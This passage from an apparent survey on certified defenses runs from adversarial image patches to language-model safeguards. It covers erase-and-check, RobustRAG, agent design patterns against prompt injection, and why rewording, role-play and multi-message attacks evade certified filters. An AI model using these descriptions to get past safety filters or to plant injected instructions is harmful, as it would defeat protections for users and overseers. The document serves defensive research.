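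Large attacks can be inconspicuous too. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people rated 80.7% of the images with camouflaged attacks of unrestricted size as natural, compared with 19.0% of those with ordinary patches. Dutta and Zhang's patches, which participants rarely noticed, covered 14% of the image. In further tests, enlarging these patches made them more effective and, by computed measures of similarity, harder to perceive. A larger area probably lets the attacker make a smaller change at each pixel. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) found a related effect with semi-transparent patches, but did not check its measure of obtrusiveness against human judgement.

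None of these studies showed people the same kind of patch at several sizes, so size could still matter when the pattern is eye-catching. Participants also had to look for alterations or judge how natural an image looked, which passers-by don't do. Visibility doesn't deter an attacker if nobody looks at the images.

The argument from cost is stronger, but it depends on the setting. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes an extreme case. Its digital patches were 160 pixels wide, in aerial images where each pixel covers 0.3 m of ground, so a real patch of that size would measure 48 by 48 m. The printed patches were about 40 times narrower and did not work, plausibly because of the difference in scale. In such images, most attackers could not make a patch that exceeds a certified limit of a few dozen pixels.

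On a traffic sign, exceeding a 2% limit is easy. A sticker that covers 8% of the picture is only twice as wide as one that covers 2%, and a second small sticker is no harder to add than the first. Switching to another method can be harder. A lens sticker requires access to the camera, a projector has to compete with daylight, and the shadows and light in the traffic-sign tests did less damage than the printed patches. A defender who also certifies against larger patches and two patches at once therefore makes attacks more difficult, although fewer images will qualify for a certificate.

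## What carries over to safeguards without a bounded attacker

The proof of one-mask agreement works because some mask always hides the whole patch and the classifier can still recognize the rest of the image. It needs three conditions, none of them specific to images:

- Coverage: a manageable number of tests covers every place where the attacker's influence could be.
- Removal: in at least one of those tests, a single operation removes that influence entirely.
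- Sufficiency: what remains after the removal is enough to do the task.

Coverage and removal are worth little without sufficiency. For example, if an attack changes every pixel very slightly, a grey square over the whole picture removes the attack completely but leaves nothing to classify.

Attacks on language models are more varied. An attacker may add text to a request, plant a document where the model will read it, or write the whole request.

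### Deleting the attacker's words

A language model that normally refuses harmful requests may comply if the user adds a string of text that an attacker has optimized for this purpose. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a detector for such prompts called erase-and-check. It relies on a safety filter, a separate model that labels a text as harmful or safe. In the simplest version, the attacker can add text only at the end. The program works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and deletes at most d of them:

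1. It runs the filter on the whole prompt.
2. It deletes the last token and runs the filter again, and repeats this until d tokens are gone.
3. It flags the prompt if the filter has flagged any of these d + 1 texts.

Suppose an attacker adds a suffix α of at most d tokens to a harmful request P. At some point the program has deleted exactly the suffix, and the remaining text is P. If the filter flags P on its own, the program must flag the attacked prompt too. The theorem states this as an average over a set of harmful requests, so that it also covers filters with a random element:

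E[ EC(P + α) ] ≥ E[ h(P) ] for every α of at most d tokens

Here h(P) is 1 if the filter flags P and 0 if it doesn't, and EC is the same for erase-and-check.

As with a mask, the content of the attacker's text doesn't matter. Sufficiency is easier to meet than in images, because the right deletion restores the original request exactly, while a mask also hides part of the scene. The filter only has to recognize intact harmful requests, so its ordinary detection rate is also the certified rate for any d. Using Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, they certified all 120 in the test set. However, 120 requests are too few to rule out a miss rate of about 2.5%, and the training and test requests came from the same collection.

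Hardly anyone wants to make a safe request look harmful, so the rule needs only one flagged text to treat a request as harmful. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same texts could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, and often fewer, because a request stops looking harmful once too much of it is missing.

Erase-and-check produces more false positives than the filter alone, because it flags a safe prompt if the filter flags any shortened version of it. For example, a question about how to build a bomb shelter can look harmful without its last word. With up to 20 deletions, erase-and-check wrongly flagged about 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 2% with DistilBERT. These rates are probably lower than they would be in real use. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts, which average about 15 tokens and ask for things like a description of Marie Curie's life, while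 real prompts are often longer and less obviously harmless.

### Why scattered words are harder than a block

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The table is for a request of 100 tokens to which the attacker has added 10.

| Position of the added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 11 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,056 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 4.7 × 10¹³ |

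The last figure is the number of ways to choose 10 tokens out of 110. At a million checks per second, one prompt would take about a year and a half. Kumar and colleagues ran this version with DistilBERT on their short prompts, and the time per prompt rose from 0.3 seconds for two scattered tokens to 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six.

More checks also create more chances for a false positive. If the filter wrongly flagged one safe text in a thousand and its errors were independent, 11 checks would produce a false positive on 1.1% of safe prompts, and 1,056 checks would produce one on 65%. In practice the texts overlap heavily, so the errors are correlated. DistilBERT, which was also trained on shortened safe prompts, still classified 98.3% of safe prompts correctly when the program deleted blocks of up to 30 tokens.

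For a single block, the defender could use the method that reduced 37,249 patch positions to 36 masks. For a 110-token prompt, the same formula gives 11 deletions of 19 tokens each, at least one of which would remove the whole of any block of up to 10 tokens. But the filter would have to recognize a request that is missing at least nine of its own tokens.

The trick doesn't make the scattered case practical. A check that deletes half of the prompt, or 55 tokens, covers about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ of the 4.7 × 10¹³ possible choices of ten tokens. The defender would still need at least 1,600 checks, and the filter would receive only half of the text in each one. Patches are therefore easy to cover mainly because their pixels are next to each other. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, far more than ten, and no defender could check every way of scattering that many over an image.

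### Guarantees that depend on the number of edits

Some defenses change the prompt at random instead of searching for the attacker's text. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, alters random characters in each and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and instead assumes that the attack then fails with probability at least 1 − ε. Both assumptions depend on how fragile the attack is, which the attacker can influence. Random edits don't guarantee the removal condition, because a few of them may leave a less fragile attack intact.

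*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) limits the attacker instead, to R edited tokens. The defense classifies random samples of k out of the N tokens that carry the prompt's meaning. The chance that a sample contains none of the edited tokens is

C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 tokens out of 100, this is 80% for one edit, 9.5% for ten, and about one in eleven million for fifty. An attacker who rewords the whole request leaves practically no clean samples, so a guarantee of this kind doesn't reach them.

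### Separate documents restore the bound

Text sometimes arrives in pieces that the attacker can't merge. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches passages from a search engine or database, and a language model uses them to answer a question. If the program puts all the passages into one prompt, a single malicious passage can affect the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which gives the model one passage at a time and then combines the answers. Two of the group had also worked on PatchCleanser.

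In the main setting, the attacker can insert one passage with any content into the ten that the program retrieves. The attacker knows the whole defense and can choose the passage's rank. The insertion pushes out the lowest-ranked passage, and the other nine stay as they were. For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the two leading answers among the genuine passages that remain, k′ malicious passages can't change the result as long as

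n₁ > n₂ + k′

With five votes against three, for example, one malicious passage can only narrow the result to five against four.

Voting doesn't work for free text, because answers that agree can be different strings, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, keeps those above a threshold, and asks the model to answer from these keywords alone. One malicious passage can raise a keyword's count by only one, so it can affect only the few keywords near the threshold. The certification program tries every combination of those few keywords and records the worst answer.

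Xiang and colleagues tested the language model Mistral-7B on 100 questions from each dataset. On multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, RobustRAG had an accuracy of 81% without an attack and a certified accuracy of 71%. When the model had to write short answers, the keyword version had an accuracy of 71% without an attack and a certified accuracy of 38%. An ordinary system scored 69% on the same task without an attack and had no guarantee. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system, a modest slowdown compared with patch defenses, which can require hundreds of masked images.

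RobustRAG meets the coverage condition without a search because the passage boundaries are already known. Isolating the passages meets the removal condition. Sufficiency is harder to meet because the answer has to be available from single passages. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that combine facts from several passages to future work. Certified accuracy also falls to zero when the attacker controls five of the ten passages.

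The bound on malicious passages needs a justification too, since one person can run several websites. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, count independent parties instead of documents. Their system protects agents, which are language models that can act through tools, for example by paying an invoice. For each piece of evidence i, let D_i be the set of parties that could each falsify it alone. The number of independent sources is then the size of the smallest group of parties that could falsify everything:

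m = min |X| such that X contains at least one member of every D_i

The package registry, a signed build record and the code repository may seem to provide three separate pieces of evidence of a software package's origin. If GitHub hosts the repository and also produces the build record, one compromise of GitHub can falsify both, so m is 2.

As with frames and sensors, certifying a value when one source may be corrupted takes three independent sources, while two are enough to notice a conflict and ask a person. Pandey and colleagues also measured how often three independent sources exist. Of 70,966 entries on sanctions lists, at most about 15% had three or more independent issuing authorities, and roughly three quarters had only one. None of the 450 software packages they examined had three. Most of these facts therefore can't be certified this way.

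### When the attacker writes the whole request

A patched photograph has a clean original, the scene as it would look without the sticker. A harmful request that a user has written from beginning to end has no such original, and this is where the conditions break down:

- Rewording: the attacker may have chosen every word. Deleting all of them removes the attacker's influence but leaves no request to judge.
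- Role-play: a fictional frame may be a separate block around an explicit request, and erase-and-check can then still work if the block is short enough. If the request exists only through the story, deleting the story deletes the request as well.
- Several messages: each message may be harmless by itself, with the harm arising only from the combination. Deleting messages makes the conversation look safer, so no remainder exposes the attack.

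*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) and *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) found that attacks that work through the meaning of a text often get past current safeguards. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this for erase-and-check because its theorem doesn't cover prompts without a removable block. Their test supports the prediction less firmly than this argument does. They count some attacks as missed even though they describe every shortened version as unsafe, and the original rule raises an alert if even one version is flagged. The test may therefore have used a different rule.

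A better filter could still recognize many of these requests, but that would be an empirical result and wouldn't prove that the filter will catch the next rewording.

### Building a bound into the system

Prompt injection is easier to defend against than a harmful request from the user. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent reads while working for someone else. The software around the model can track where each text came from, so it can limit what untrusted text can influence.

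Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that this is how designers should obtain guarantees. They consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable ones with current language models. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees:

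- Action selector: the model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- Plan then execute: the model fixes the list of actions before it reads any untrusted text.
- Map-reduce: a separate model call processes each document and returns something harmless, such as yes or no.
- Dual model: one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads it but has no tools.
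- Code then execute: the model writes a program for the task first, and the program then handles the untrusted text.
- Context minimization: the system removes the user's own prompt before the model writes its reply.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Under plan-then-execute, the agent commits to reading the calendar and emailing only the boss before it reads any entries. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient or make the agent open another file, but it can change the email's contents. In a map-reduce design that searches for invoices, the most a malicious file can do is cause the system to count it as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by writing a fake invoice.

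In the dual-model design, the second model stores its result under a name such as VAR. The planning model can instruct the software to send VAR to someone without seeing its content. Coverage needs no search because the software labels the untrusted text, and removal consists of withholding that text from the planner. Sufficiency depends on the task, since the planner has to choose the right actions without access to the text.

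*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) turns this idea into a theorem that a computer has checked. It is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label for its origin, and each step of the program passes the label on. The theorem is a form of noninterference, which roughly means that for any two untrusted inputs u and u′,

Pr[ trusted behaviour | u ] = Pr[ trusted behaviour | u′ ]

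This corresponds to the step in the patch proof where two masked images are identical. The theorem is "termination-insensitive", so untrusted text could still affect whether the program finishes.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a reason for placing the bound outside the model. Current language models convert instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation, so they can't reliably tell who each piece of text came from. Training doesn't fix this, because a finite set of examples can't guarantee the same behaviour for every possible wording. The paper concludes that perfect prevention is impossible without an enforced separation.

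### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating instructions from data misses the attacks that will matter most and also blocks legitimate work. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The danger is that the claim may be false. A defender could easily find and delete this claim because it is a single sentence. But if the approval is real, the agent needs that sentence to do its job, so the sufficiency condition fails.

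They support this with an impossibility argument. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent after all available checks, but the approval is genuine in one and forged in the other. The agent must act with the same probability a in both, so it carries out the attack with probability a and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − a. The two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. The situation resembles the photograph of a 30 km/h sign that a printed 8 has made indistinguishable from an 80 sign.

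The argument applies only if such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify. A signed approval or a call to the department head would let the agent tell the two situations apart. They predict that such pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy, which is plausible because people delegate vaguely and an agent can't check everything it reads.

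The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that isolation may severely reduce an agent's usefulness on complex tasks. They differ over which tasks deserve priority. As in the dispute over certificates and security, much depends on whether real attackers must stay within the bound.

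Pandey and colleagues compared the options on simulated payments, where the payee and amount have to come from documents that an attacker may have altered. A simplified version of the isolation approach made no payments at all, because every value came from an untrusted source. Their own system made no wrong payments and paid the correct amount to the correct payee in 96% to 100% of cases. The comparison favours their method, since each payment had several independent sources. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, each fact has only one source, and they acknowledge that any defense based on corroboration would always refuse to act there.

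Refusing a payment does little harm if a person can confirm the account number, so a strict bound makes sense even when it stops many legitimate transactions. A bound can also limit a malicious user. For example, a customer service program that can only send one of three prepared replies can't produce harmful instructions, however the user words the request. A general assistant has no such list because the user's text is meant to determine the answer.
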